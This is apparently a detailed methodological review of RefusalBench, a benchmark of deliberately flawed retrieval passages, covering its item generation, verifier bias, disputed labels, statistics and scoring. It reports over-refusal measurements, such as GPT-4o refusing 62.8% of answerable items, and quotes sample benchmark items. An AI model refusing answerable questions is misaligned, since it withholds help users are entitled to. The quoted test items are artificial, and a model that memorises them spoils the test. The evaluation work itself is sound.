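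| Does the change prevent a confident answer? | No, page 4 still gives one | Yes |
| Would a good system respond as expected? | No, it would answer | Yes, it would refuse |
| Would it refuse for the intended reason? | No, it has no reason to refuse | Yes, because of the contradiction |

The last check is separate because a draft can correctly call for a refusal but be labeled with the wrong reason. If the two figures might refer to a calendar year and a financial year, the right reason is ambiguity. A model that gave this reason would lose the point because the item is labeled a contradiction.

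### Verification, sampling and audit

All four models verify every draft, including their own, and a single rejection excludes it. Muhamed and colleagues chose this strict rule because the verifiers often disagreed and some were lenient towards their own work.

A verifier has an easier task than the model under test. It sees the original item, the correct answer, the levers and the writer's explanation of the change, while the model under test sees only the damaged version. All four verifiers can therefore recognise a flaw that the same models miss when nobody points it out.

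Requiring unanimity can also remove good items from the test. If one verifier wrongly treats page 4 as more authoritative than a summary table, for example, the test will lose Draft B. Verifiers are most likely to disagree on borderline cases, so the finished test probably has fewer of them than real documents do.

Muhamed and colleagues sampled 1,600 single-passage items from the surviving drafts, with 400 from each writer. Most of the 18 combinations have between 90 and 94 items, but medium ambiguity has only 69 and high ambiguity has 71.

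The ten-passage set is much less even, because the researchers let the number of items for each flaw vary with how hard it was to produce. Muhamed and colleagues count 527 false-premise items but only 92 with an epistemic mismatch. False premises make up more than a third of the set, so a model that handles them well will get an inflated overall score. Medium-intensity ambiguity has 14 items, so one response changes a model's score there by seven percentage points.

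Finally, a human expert audited 180 items from each set, ten for each combination, and approved about 90% of them. The audit guards against mistakes that all four verifiers share, which a unanimous vote would miss.

### Which flaws are hard to write

The table gives the share of verdicts that were passes, across all pairs of writer and verifier.

| Category | Single passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
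| Ambiguity | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| Missing information | 92.8% | 72.5% |
| Granularity mismatch | 93.8% | 78.7% |
| False premise | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Contradiction | 97.2% | 89.6% |
| Epistemic mismatch | 97.8% | 76.7% |

Since each draft needed four passes, the share that survived was lower. In the ten-passage comparison, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 38% of Nova Pro's drafts, so at most 38% could have passed unanimously.

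Ambiguity is hard to create because it depends on the whole passage. A writer can create a contradiction with one sentence, but a phrase stays ambiguous only if no other detail settles its meaning. The East India Company example has this problem. In the damaged version, the question is when "the company" took control of India, and there is an added detail that the Dutch East India Company set up posts there in the same period. Only the British company has a date, so many readers would probably still answer 1611.

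Missing information became much harder to create with ten passages, probably because the writer has to remove the fact from all of them. Muhamed and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the writer must keep several passages consistent and stop the extra context from resolving the problem. The number of passages hardly affected false premises, whose pass rate rose slightly.

The fall for epistemic mismatch is more surprising, and the researchers don't explain it. It may happen because web documents contain more opinions and forecasts than Wikipedia does. If a passage includes an analyst's forecast, a question about next year's sales may have an answer after all.

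#### Low intensity against high

A low-intensity draft can be too mild or too severe, whereas a high-intensity draft can hardly be too severe. For a low-intensity contradiction, the Harlow writer needs a real discrepancy that leaves $10 million as the answer. Changing page 31 to $9.98 million works because a reader will attribute the difference to rounding. Changing it to $9.7 million might make the verifiers disagree about whether $10 million is still the answer, and changing it to "$10.0 million" would create no discrepancy.

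This fits DeepSeek-R1, whose pass rate on the single-passage set rose with intensity, but not all models follow the pattern. GPT-4o's pass rate was 82.7% at low intensity, 76.5% at medium and 79.7% at high. Nova Pro also did worst at medium. Medium-intensity drafts are difficult in their own way because the flaw must clearly prevent an answer without being extreme. Muhamed and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o struggles to balance several constraints of this kind.

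The choice of writer mattered more than the intensity. DeepSeek-R1 was about 20 to 26 percentage points ahead of Nova Pro at every intensity level. All four writers are now old models, so a current model's rates may be different.

### Making new items for each round

A fixed test becomes less useful once models have trained on its items. The procedure can produce new items, so Muhamed and colleagues recommend generating a fresh sample for each round of testing and give a statistical argument for doing so.

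Suppose a tester uses the same *n* items in every round. The probability that the measured score is ever wrong by more than *ε* is at most

2 exp(−2*n*(*ε* − Δ)²), as long as Δ is smaller than *ε*.

Here Δ is the largest gap between what the items originally measured and what they should measure in a later round. Once Δ reaches *ε*, the formula gives no guarantee, and adding more items of the same kind doesn't help. With *m* fresh items in each round, Δ disappears and the bound is the sum of 2 exp(−2*mε*²) over the rounds. For ten rounds, about 1,200 fresh items per round are enough to keep every score within five percentage points of the true value with 95% probability.

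The argument assumes that the fresh items are independent of each other, which RefusalBench's items aren't. Its 1,600 single-passage items come from 100 base questions, with about 16 versions of each, so a tester learns less from them than from 1,600 unrelated items. A proper fresh sample would need new base questions as well as new damage. Even that sample wouldn't fully protect against a developer who trains a model on the levers themselves, a risk that Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge.

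### Other ways to alter evidence

There are simpler ways to damage a passage than choosing from 176 levers. Each isolates something different, but each can leave a clue that lets a model respond correctly for the wrong reason, or leave the question answerable, which makes the label wrong.

| Method | Harlow example | What it isolates | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove both revenue figures | Whether the model notices that a needed fact is absent | The figure may follow from other details |
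| Irrelevant replacement | Substitute a passage about a football club | Whether the model notices that it has no evidence | The change of topic is obvious |
| Swapping a name or number | Change both figures to $12 million | Whether the model follows the passage or its memory | A figure that the tester misses creates a contradiction |
| Hand-written edit | An expert makes the smallest change that alters the right response | The distinction the expert has in mind | The expert's habits and blind spots |
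| Lever and verifiers | Draft B | One named flaw at a set intensity | The writer's style, and flaws that all the verifiers miss |

#### Deletion

A tester can delete a fact openly or silently, and RefusalBench has levers for both. "Price Redacted", described earlier, deletes a fact openly, while "Answer Clause Excised" silently removes the clause that contains the answer. The open version is easier to check, but a model may refuse simply because the word "undisclosed" appears in the text.

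A silent deletion gives no such hint, but the reader may still be able to infer the answer from the remaining text. If the Harlow report still says that revenue rose by a quarter from $8 million in 2022, the reader can work out the missing $10 million. The Linguistics Olympiad puzzles had the same problem. A deletion may also leave enough evidence for a more general answer, a case that *CLADE* (2026) studies with paired edits.

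#### Replacement with an irrelevant passage

Replacing the whole passage almost guarantees that the evidence no longer contains the answer, but it also changes the topic. A model could then refuse only because the question is about a toolmaker and the passage is about a football club. The same model might answer confidently from a Harlow report that lacks the revenue figure.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) treats whether passages are relevant and whether they are sufficient as different problems. Its task is to judge whether passages contain everything needed for a complete answer, including any intermediate facts. Good results with irrelevant passages are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle the more common case, where a search finds the right document but the document lacks the answer.

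#### Swapping a name or number

The effect of a swap depends on how many mentions the tester changes. If the tester changes the figure to $12 million only on page 31, the passage contradicts itself and the model should refuse. If the tester changes it on both pages, the passage is coherent but false, a case RefusalBench leaves out. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compares such misleading evidence with supportive, degraded and missing evidence for the same questions.

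In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first asked each model the questions without any documents. They then edited the statement containing the answer so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type, such as *Uncharted* in place of *Tomb Raider*. They counted a model as misled only on questions it had answered correctly without documents. This baseline, which RefusalBench's filter lacks, separates models that abandoned a correct answer from those that never gave one.

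Even these small edits often go wrong. Human annotators checked 1,000 of them to see whether the passage supported the new answer, kept the relation that the question asked about, read fluently, and no longer showed the old answer. Between 94% and 97% of the edits passed each check, but only 88.1% passed all four. Because the edits had been checked, Zhou and colleagues could remove the faulty ones and measure the effect. Their main comparison, between two instructions about trusting documents, changed by just half a percentage point.

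#### Contrast sets written by hand

Gardner and colleagues call the expert edits described earlier "contrast sets". For one reading test, they changed words in the question to their opposites, such as "shortest" to "longest", or changed dates in the passage to reverse the order of two events.

They recommended that a dataset's own authors write the edits, because they know best what the dataset should test. They also advised against using a model's responses to guide the edits, since that would bias the test towards that model's weaknesses. RefusalBench departs from this advice by keeping base questions that models get right, whereas most datasets that use models keep questions they get wrong.

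Writing edits by hand can be fairly quick. Edits for a grammar task took 15 minutes each, but edits for most of their datasets took one to three. At that speed, RefusalBench's 3,106 items would take roughly 50 to 155 hours, although edits across ten passages would probably be slower. The main advantage of automation may be that anyone can repeat the procedure on new documents, with the category and intensity specified in advance.

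In 2020, Gardner and colleagues argued that edits that change the right answer would be very hard to automate, because in most cases this would require a model that could already do the task being tested. RefusalBench suggests that this is less of an obstacle than it seemed, because producing a flaw on request is easier than noticing one unprompted. GPT-4o was one of the models that wrote and verified the single-passage items, and verifiers passed 93.8% of the drafts with a granularity mismatch. When GPT-4o took the test, it did not correctly name any of these mismatches.

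## Checking that the test measures what it claims

GPT-4o did not name a single granularity mismatch. It may be bad at recognising them, or some of the labels may be wrong. The score would be the same either way, so a tester has to check the items.

### The human audit

Muhamed and colleagues relied on a single expert in computational linguistics for their audit of 180 items from each set. The expert passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items. Ambiguity did worst in both sets, at 88.3% and 83.3%. (The first of these figures must contain a small error, because each category had 30 items and no number of passes out of 30 comes to 88.3%.)

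With samples of this size, the true rates could plausibly be from 88% to 96% for the first set and from 83% to 92% for the second. If the audit is representative, about 110 of the 1,600 single-passage items and 160 of the 1,506 ten-passage items are faulty. A model with perfect judgement could lose 7 points on the first set and 11 on the second, so a gap of a few points between two models may come from bad items.

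Like the verifiers, the expert saw the original item, the intended flaw and the lever, which makes a flaw easier to recognise. In a stricter audit, several people would see only what the model sees, and the tester would compare their responses with the label. This would also show how often careful readers disagree.

In the published paper, Muhamed and colleagues say their audit rates exceed human agreement on two well-known datasets of sentence pairs, MNLI (85.5%) and SNLI (89.0%). However, the audit rate for the ten-passage set is 88.3%, which is below the SNLI figure. The comparison is also loose, because one person approving a label is different from several people independently choosing the same one.

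### What unanimous verifiers can miss

Two verifiers that pass nearly every draft will agree most of the time even if they judge at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of drafts on which two verifiers agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each one passes drafts, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the single-passage set, Muhamed and colleagues found values from 0.061 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.442 between GPT-4o and Nova Pro, with an average of 0.190. On the ten-passage set, the highest value was 0.230, and Nova Pro passed so many drafts that they couldn't calculate a kappa for it.

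They conclude that the models apply fundamentally different criteria. This may be partly right, but kappa can also be low when rejections are rare. Suppose two verifiers read the same 100 drafts. One rejects 2 and the other rejects 12, with one rejection in common. They agree on 88 drafts, but they would agree on about 86 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11.

Some verifiers rejected very few drafts. This table, from Muhamed and colleagues' published paper, gives the share of each writer's ten-passage drafts that each verifier passed.

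| Writer | Claude Sonnet 4 as verifier | DeepSeek-R1 as verifier | GPT-4o as verifier | Nova Pro as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.7% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 78.9% | 90.7% | 99.6% |
| Nova Pro | 38.0% | 65.2% | 83.7% | 99.0% |

On average, the models passed 91.0% of their own drafts and 82.1% of each other's, a gap that Muhamed and colleagues call self-evaluation bias. The paper's text attributes these figures to the single-passage set, but they match the ten-passage table; the single-passage figures are 97.2% and 93.7%. Nova Pro looks lenient in general, although it seems to be the clearest case of this bias. It passed 99% of its own drafts, while the other verifiers passed only 62% of them on average, but it passed an even larger share of the other models' drafts. The paper describes Claude Sonnet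 4 as self-critical, but it was the strictest verifier of every model's drafts.

Requiring every verifier to approve a draft works well against leniency, because one strict verifier is enough to remove a bad draft. But strict verifiers then do most of the filtering. On the single-passage set, GPT-4o and Nova Pro passed at least 99.3% of every writer's drafts, so the other two verifiers did nearly all of it. Claude Sonnet 4, one of those two, also took the finished single-passage test and came first, perhaps partly because it had removed items whose labels it disputed. That can't be the whole explanation, because it did much worse on the ten-passage set, where it had rejected far more drafts.

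If each verifier missed a fifth of the faulty drafts, independently of the others, only about one faulty draft in 600 would survive. The audit found too many faulty items for independent misses to be a realistic explanation, so the verifiers probably miss some of the same faults. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this risk and expect it to fall as the verifiers become more varied in design and training.

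One question in the released dataset, *RefusalBench NQ*, asks who wrote "yakkity yak don't talk back". The damaged passage says that Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller wrote "Yakety Yak", and that Tommy Johnson wrote "Yakkity Yak Don't Talk Back". The second title matches the question word for word, so the natural answer is Tommy Johnson, but the expected response is to refuse because of ambiguity. Another question asks for the three layers of "the bat". Its passage describes the membranes around the brain and a baseball bat with three layers, which is the only bat mentioned. All four verifiers passed both items.

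The verifiers' eight checks also don't test whether the original item is sound. In the East India Company example, the paper's illustration uses 1611, but the dataset's accepted answers are 1612, 1757 and 1799. The passage does contain 1612, but as the year the company received the right to set up a factory in Surat. That was enough to meet the requirement that the passage contain an official answer.

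### Labels that a careful reader could dispute

The verifiers and the expert checked each item against its lever. If the lever is faulty, a draft can follow it exactly and still have the wrong label. Muhamed and colleagues print 90 of the 176 levers, each with a short example. Most are sound, but these are open to dispute:

| Passage and question | Expected response | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away." What did the dog do? | Refuse: ambiguity | It ran away. |
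| "The old man the boats." Who manned the boats? | Refuse: ambiguity | The old did. |
| John or Sarah left early, but the log doesn't specify which. Who left early? | Refuse: ambiguity | The question is clear, and the name is missing. |
| The lion is a large mammal. What is the amino acid sequence of actin in a lion? | Refuse: granularity mismatch | The passage has no information about actin at any scale. |
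| Two cities have different speed limits, and there is no nationwide limit. What is the national speed limit? | Refuse: granularity mismatch | The question has a false premise, which comes first in the order of precedence. |
| A data breach exposed personal information. Is the breach good? | Answer: "No." | The question asks for a value judgement, which has its own refusal code. |

The lever has the writer nest clauses until they are nearly impossible to follow, which makes a sentence difficult but not ambiguous. The sentence about the dog has only one meaning: the rat bit the cat, the cat chased the dog, and the dog ran away. Treating it as ambiguous is a particularly bad error in a test, because a model that gives up will get the point over one that reads the sentence correctly.

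At least three of the ten printed granularity levers that call for a refusal look more like cases of missing information. Besides the lion, one asks about the units inside a processor core when the passage only names the chipset. Another asks how stable a system is over a century when the passage only gives its network delay. Models often reply "missing information" to granularity items, which seems right in cases like these. GPT-4o's zero is therefore partly due to the labels, though we can't tell from the printed examples how much.

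#### False premises that the model should ignore

For low-intensity false premises, the labels seem to conflict with the prompt given to the tested models. One example asks for the CEO of InnoTech, "the Google subsidiary". The passage names the CEO but doesn't mention Google, and the expected response is the CEO's name. But the prompt defines a false premise as one that the context contradicts or doesn't support, and it gives this refusal code the highest precedence. A model that applies the definition literally will refuse, and RefusalBench will count that as a false refusal.

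This conflict alone could give a model a false refusal rate of 39% on the ten-passage set. By Muhamed and colleagues' item counts, low-intensity false premises make up 177 of the 450 answerable items in that set, and 94 of the 536 in the single-passage set.

The best defence is that the prompt begins by telling the model to answer whenever the passage supports a complete and faithful answer. The refusal codes apply only when it doesn't. On this reading, the mistake about Google is no reason to withhold the CEO's name. I think this is the intended reading, but a model that adopts the other reading has misunderstood the instructions, not been too cautious about evidence.

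The other disputed labels can also be partly defended. The order of precedence settles many overlaps, but only when both categories fit, and in the lion example only one does. The printed examples are shorter than real items. The expert also approved 90.0% of the sampled granularity items in the single-passage set and 86.7% in the other, but this is weaker evidence for the labels than it looks, because the expert used the rubric to judge whether each item followed the lever.

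### A missing comparison

The false refusal rate is meant to show how a model reacts to harmless damage. But the prompt lists seven refusal codes with descriptions, which may make the model refuse more often. The ten-passage prompt goes further by instructing the model to look for linguistic problems before answering, and not to ignore or filter out problematic language.

A tester could separate these effects by running the undamaged items under the same prompt. Muhamed and colleagues report no such results. They did select base questions that models had answered correctly, but they don't say whether the models had the menu when answering.

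GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable single-passage items. If it would refuse 5% of the undamaged ones under the same prompt, then small flaws account for most of its false refusals. If it would refuse 55%, they account for very little. Four conditions would settle the matter:

| | Simple instruction to answer from the passage | Instruction with refusal codes |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged item | Baseline | Adds the menu |
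| Low-intensity item | Adds the flaw | Adds both, as in RefusalBench |

This would take little work, because each set has only 100 undamaged items and *RefusalBench NQ* includes the original question and passage for every altered one. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, small enough to tell 5% from 55%.

The test's list of seven reasons to refuse probably also reduces missed refusals. A deployed system usually has no such list, so it may miss more flaws than the same model did in the test.

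### Why fresh items help, and when they don't

The case for generating new items in each round rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. If a model gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of *n* independent items, then

P(measured score is wrong by more than *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²).

Suppose a tester wants the score to be within five percentage points of the true value with 95% probability. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

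*n* = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 738.

So 738 fresh items are enough for one round, compared with about 1,200 per round for ten rounds. These counts are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality assumes almost nothing about the scores. The usual approximation for a percentage would give about 385 items for one round.

The bound for fixed tests comes from the same inequality. The total error is at most the sampling error plus the drift Δ, so it can exceed *ε* only if the sampling error exceeds *ε* − Δ. Replacing *ε* with *ε* − Δ in the inequality gives a bound of 2 exp(−2*n*(*ε* − Δ)²). If Δ is three percentage points, the tester needs 4,612 items instead of 738.

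If Δ is larger than *ε*, adding items makes things worse because it brings the score closer to a value that is no longer correct. Muhamed and colleagues prove that the probability of an error above *ε* in at least one round is then at least 1 − 2 exp(−2*n*(Δ − *ε*)²). With a drift of ten points and 1,600 items, there is a more than 99.9% chance that the score will be off by over five points in at least one round.

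The theorem is about a change in which test cases matter, while the model's score on each item stays the same. Memorisation instead raises the model's score on the leaked items without improving its ability. The same reasoning still applies if Δ stands for the points gained by memorising.

Training on the levers would inflate scores on fresh tests as much as on old ones, because a model that had learned to refuse whenever the phrase "an undisclosed amount" appears would do so in both. Muhamed and colleagues reply that the model would still have to apply what it had learned to new passages, which is harder than recalling an answer. That's true, but the new passages might differ only in topic. A tester could check for this by keeping some levers private and measuring whether the model does worse on them.

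The figure of 738 also applies to each score separately. Most of the 18 combinations in the single-passage set have about 90 items, so Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a margin of only about 14 percentage points for each of their scores.

#### Sixteen versions of each question

All of these calculations assume that the items are independent, but each base question in the single-passage set has about 16 versions. A model's prior knowledge of the East India Company, or its difficulty with that passage, may affect its answers to all 16.

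Survey statisticians handle this problem with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. With *m* items per group it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* measures how similar the results are within a group. It is 0 if versions of the same question are no more alike than any other items, and 1 if a model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Dividing 1,600 by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

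| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Margin of error for a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,600 | 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 914 | 3.2 points |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 640 | 3.9 points |
| 0.2 | 4 | 400 | 4.9 points |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 188 | 7.1 points |

Muhamed and colleagues don't report *ρ*. They estimated standard errors of less than two percentage points for refusal accuracy by repeatedly resampling the results, but they don't say whether they resampled single items or whole groups. Only resampling whole groups accounts for the grouping. The problem is usually smaller when two models are tested on the same items, because a confusing passage tends to lower both scores.

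Writing more versions of the same questions helps less and less. With 100 base questions, the number of equivalent independent items cannot exceed 100/*ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.2, the limit is 500, so adding damaged versions of these questions could never match 738 independent items.

### Clues that give an item away

A model can get the right label for the wrong reason if damaged items look different from sound ones. The lever "Multi-pronoun Braid" comes with an example in which Anna tells Beth "that she should remind her that she was late". In *RefusalBench NQ*, Anna and Beth also appear in passages on unrelated subjects. In a passage on British Hong Kong, Anna tells Beth that "she was important to the British Empire", and in one on whooping cough, Anna tells Beth about developing the vaccine. A model could label these items correctly by learning to refuse whenever Anna and Beth appear.

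Low-intensity items partly prevent a model from passing by refusing every altered item, because they are altered too and should be answered. But their alterations are milder, so a model can still use strange wording as a cue to refuse.

Readers can tell before seeing the passage that some questions, such as "What color is sadness?", have no factual answer. Such an item tests whether a model recognises an odd question, but barely tests how it reads evidence.

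*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) describes a way to look for these clues. Its system takes a question, a proposed answer and some passages, and classifies the passages as supporting the answer, refuting it or being insufficient. The paper compares this system with crude methods that can't really do the task. One uses only the passages, another uses only their length, and a third counts the words shared by the answer and the passages. The artifact ratio is the best crude method's score divided by the system's score. A ratio near or above 1 means that success on the test doesn't require understanding.

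Their first attempt failed this check. They had removed or replaced evidence for claims in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and the ratio was 1.21 for length and 1.41 for shared words. They kept this dataset only as a warning. Their main benchmark has 4,026 examples made from 900 questions that require combining several facts. Its highest ratio was 0.68, again for shared words, which they regard as a moderate risk. They also kept all versions of a question in the same part of the data, so the system couldn't train on one version and be tested on another.

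The ratio depends on the system as well as the data, so a better system would lower it even if every clue remained. Qiu and colleagues therefore also kept the question and answer fixed and compared the system's confidence with full and with degraded evidence. Its confidence was lower with the degraded evidence in every comparison involving partial, insufficient or irrelevant passages. This is reassuring, but removing a supporting passage often removes shared words too, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out the simplest shortcut.

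They also tested the system without the retrieval scores, which came from how they had built the benchmark and might have revealed the label. The system's result fell from 0.895 to 0.837 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still did far better than simpler ways of combining the same judgements about each passage, but some of its original lead had come from information that a real system might not have.

RefusalBench could use most of this protocol. One could train a simple classifier to predict "answer" or "refuse" from the question alone, the passage alone or the length, keeping all versions of a base question together. For contradictions and missing information the question never changes, so a classifier given only the question should do no better than chance. Its accuracy on false premises would show how many of them a model can detect without reading the evidence.

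### Evidence that nobody damaged on purpose

A test with correct labels and no obvious clues can still give a poor idea of how models handle real documents. Qiu and colleagues found that their system outscored GPT-4o on one test but not on another. On 438 of their controlled examples, their system scored 0.895 and GPT-4o scored 0.728. On HaluBench, a dataset of more natural answers labeled by whether the source supports them, GPT-4o scored 0.739 at finding the unsupported answers and their system scored 0.334. Their system had trained on controlled examples, and HaluBench has longer answers and different labels, so they can't attribute the reversal to any single difference. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a system based on synthetic flaws alone.

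In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) compared synthetic evidence with passages from the web. They took 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed and gathered up to five pieces of evidence for each, mostly through Google and Bing. Their dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Two people judged whether each piece of evidence was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

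Half of the evidence in DRUID was insufficient or had no clear stance, while the evidence in the two synthetic comparison datasets always settled the claim. DRUID's evidence also conflicted less often with what a model had learned in training. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID did so, compared with 97% of the supporting evidence in one synthetic dataset and 71% of the refuting evidence in the other.

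The models also behaved differently on DRUID than on the synthetic datasets. Hagström and colleagues measured how far a passage moved a model's probabilities in the direction it supported. With refuting evidence in the synthetic datasets, the probabilities often moved the wrong way. This rarely happened in DRUID, where supporting evidence also had a weaker effect. No single property of a passage, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted its influence well. The study covered only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, so these effects may differ in size in current models. The finding about how often web searches return insufficient evidence doesn't depend on the model.

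RefusalBench is less artificial than those two datasets because it starts with real passages and changes them. But Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may not capture the messiness of real sources. The unanimity rule probably makes the test even less realistic by removing borderline items. DRUID keeps borderline cases. Its insufficient evidence can lean towards or against a claim, and agreement among its annotators varied a lot between sources of claims.

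Real documents also have a different mix of flaws from the test. Suppose a model correctly refuses 95% of questions with missing information and 30% of those with a granularity mismatch. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 62.5%. In a company where nine out of ten flawed cases involve missing information and the rest involve a granularity mismatch, the same model would score 88.5%. To find the right weights, the company would need to collect and label a sample of its own failed searches, and it could then test the model directly on that sample.

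## Scoring answers, hedges and refusals

On a refusal test, a model can fail an answerable item by giving a wrong answer or refusing, and an unanswerable item by answering or by refusing for the wrong reason. Most of the scores in RefusalBench can be calculated by sorting every response into one of six groups and counting the responses in each.

| Items | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| Answerable (*A* items) | *C* correct answers, *W* wrong answers, *F* false refusals |
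| Unanswerable (*U* items) | *R* refusals with the right reason, *X* refusals with the wrong reason, *M* missed refusals |

Muhamed and colleagues define their main metrics as follows, here written in terms of these counts.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| False refusal rate | *F* / *A* |
| Missed refusal rate | *M* / *U* |
| Answer accuracy | *C* / *A* |
| Refusal accuracy | *R* / *U* |
| Category accuracy | *R* / (*R* + *X*) |
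| Detection F1 | 2(*R* + *X*) / [2(*R* + *X*) + *F* + *M*] |
| Calibrated Refusal Score | (answer accuracy + refusal accuracy) / 2 |

Detection F1 measures whether the model refuses when it should, regardless of the reason it gives. It combines precision (the share of refusals that were needed) with recall (the share of needed refusals that the model made). Category accuracy measures how often the model gives the right reason when it refuses an unanswerable item. Refusal accuracy requires both a refusal and the right reason, so it equals category accuracy multiplied by the share of unanswerable items that the model refused.

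For the single-passage set, a judge grades each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. For the ten-passage set, a correct answer must address what the user asked, and passages marked in advance as relevant must support every claim. An answer that relies on any other passage counts as wrong, even if it is true.

Under these definitions, the missed refusal rate and the share of unanswerable items that a model refused should add up to 100%. For GPT-4o on the single-passage set, Muhamed and colleagues report 4.3% and 88.4%, which leaves 7.3% unaccounted for. The remainder may be replies that the judge couldn't classify, or one of the figures may be wrong.

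Going by the counts, GPT-4o refused between 1,280 and 1,360 items when 1,064 called for it, so it refused about 20% to 27% too often. They also say that it refused 14.6 times more often than necessary, but they got that figure by dividing its false refusal rate of 62.8% by its missed refusal rate, and those rates are shares of different groups of items.

### A model that refuses everything

Suppose 200 of a test's 300 items are unanswerable, and the six kinds of flaw are about equally common. The table compares three invented models. The first refuses every item as "missing information", which is the right reason for 33 of the 200 unanswerable items. The second answers every item and gets 90 of the 100 answerable ones right. The third, a selective model, answers 80 of the answerable items, 76 of them correctly, and refuses 160 of the unanswerable ones, 120 of them for the right reason.

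| | Refuses everything | Answers everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Missed refusal rate | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Answer accuracy | 0% | 90% | 76% |
| Refusal accuracy | 16.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Category accuracy | 16.5% | undefined | 75% |
| Detection F1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Calibrated Refusal Score | 8.3% | 45% | 68% |

The model that refuses everything has a detection F1 of 0.80, because its 300 refusals include all 200 necessary ones. The selective model is far more useful but scores only 0.04 higher. Refusing everything can score this well outside the invented test too. With the item counts that Muhamed and colleagues give for the single-passage set, a model that refused every item as missing information would also have an F1 of 0.80, and a Calibrated Refusal Score of 8.6%.

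The F1 is so high because most of the items are unanswerable. A model that refuses everything has an F1 of 2*u*/(1 + *u*), where *u* is the share of items that are unanswerable. In a deployed system where a tenth of the questions lack an answer, the same model's F1 would be 0.18.

The Calibrated Refusal Score exposes this model, but it is generous to the one that answers everything. That model gets 45% without ever noticing a flaw. (Despite its name, the score has nothing to do with calibration, since it makes no use of the model's confidence.)

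Refusal accuracy alone can also mislead if one flaw is much more common than the rest. In the ten-passage set, false premises account for 350 of the 1,056 unanswerable items. A model that replied "false premise" to everything would have a refusal accuracy of 33%, higher than that of three of the nine leading models in the study.

Testers should therefore report the false refusal rate, the missed refusal rate, answer accuracy, refusal accuracy, and the numbers of answerable and unanswerable items. Readers can recover all six counts from these figures and use the counts to calculate every other score in the table. Testers should also report refusal accuracy separately for each kind of flaw, because the overall score depends on the mix of flaws.

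### Stated confidence

A model can also say how sure it is. Muhamed and colleagues asked for one of five levels with each response, from "very uncertain" (below 30%) to "very confident" (90–100%). They then calculated the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |acc<sub>b</sub> − conf<sub>b</sub>|

*N* is the total number of responses, *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number at confidence level *b*, acc<sub>b</sub> is the share of those that were correct, and conf<sub>b</sub> is the midpoint of the level. Suppose a model gives 100 responses. It is "very confident" on 80 and gets 70% of those right, and it is "confident" (70–90%) on the other 20 and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.8 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.80| = 0.24.

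A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence is useful. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 63% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the user find the errors.

In RefusalBench, the models chose the top confidence level for 73% to 99% of their responses. When nearly every response has this confidence level, the ECE is close to 95% minus the model's accuracy, so it adds little to the accuracy figure. GPT-4.1, for example, was right on 40.6% of its most confident responses. That is 0.544 below 0.95, close to its ECE of 0.546.

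### Risk and coverage

If a model's confidence does vary, an operator can set a threshold below which the system abstains, as Joren and colleagues did. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. Here are four points on an invented curve for 100 questions:

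| Confidence threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| 70% | 60 | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| 50% | 80 | 16 | 80% | 20% |
| None | 100 | 30 | 100% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold from 70% to 50% adds 20 answers, half of them wrong, although the overall risk rises only from 10% to 20%. Operators can use the curve to decide whether the extra answers are worthwhile, given how much harm an error would do. The false and missed refusal rates describe only one setting of a system, so a model with more false refusals than another may just have a higher threshold. A model with lower risk at every level of coverage is better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones.

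Qiu and colleagues used risk-coverage measures to evaluate their system for judging whether passages support an answer. The usefulness of a risk-coverage curve depends on the quality of the grading and the confidence signal. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a grader that requires an exact match may mark a valid answer wrong because the answer isn't on the list of accepted forms. This makes the risk look higher than it is.

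A common confidence signal is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) tested this signal on answers with deliberately inserted unsupported facts. The signal separated these answers well from faithful ones, even after the researchers matched them by length. But it could fail when the system retrieved little evidence, because unsupported answers might still receive a high probability. Refusals matter most when evidence is missing, but a threshold chosen on good evidence may not work in those cases.

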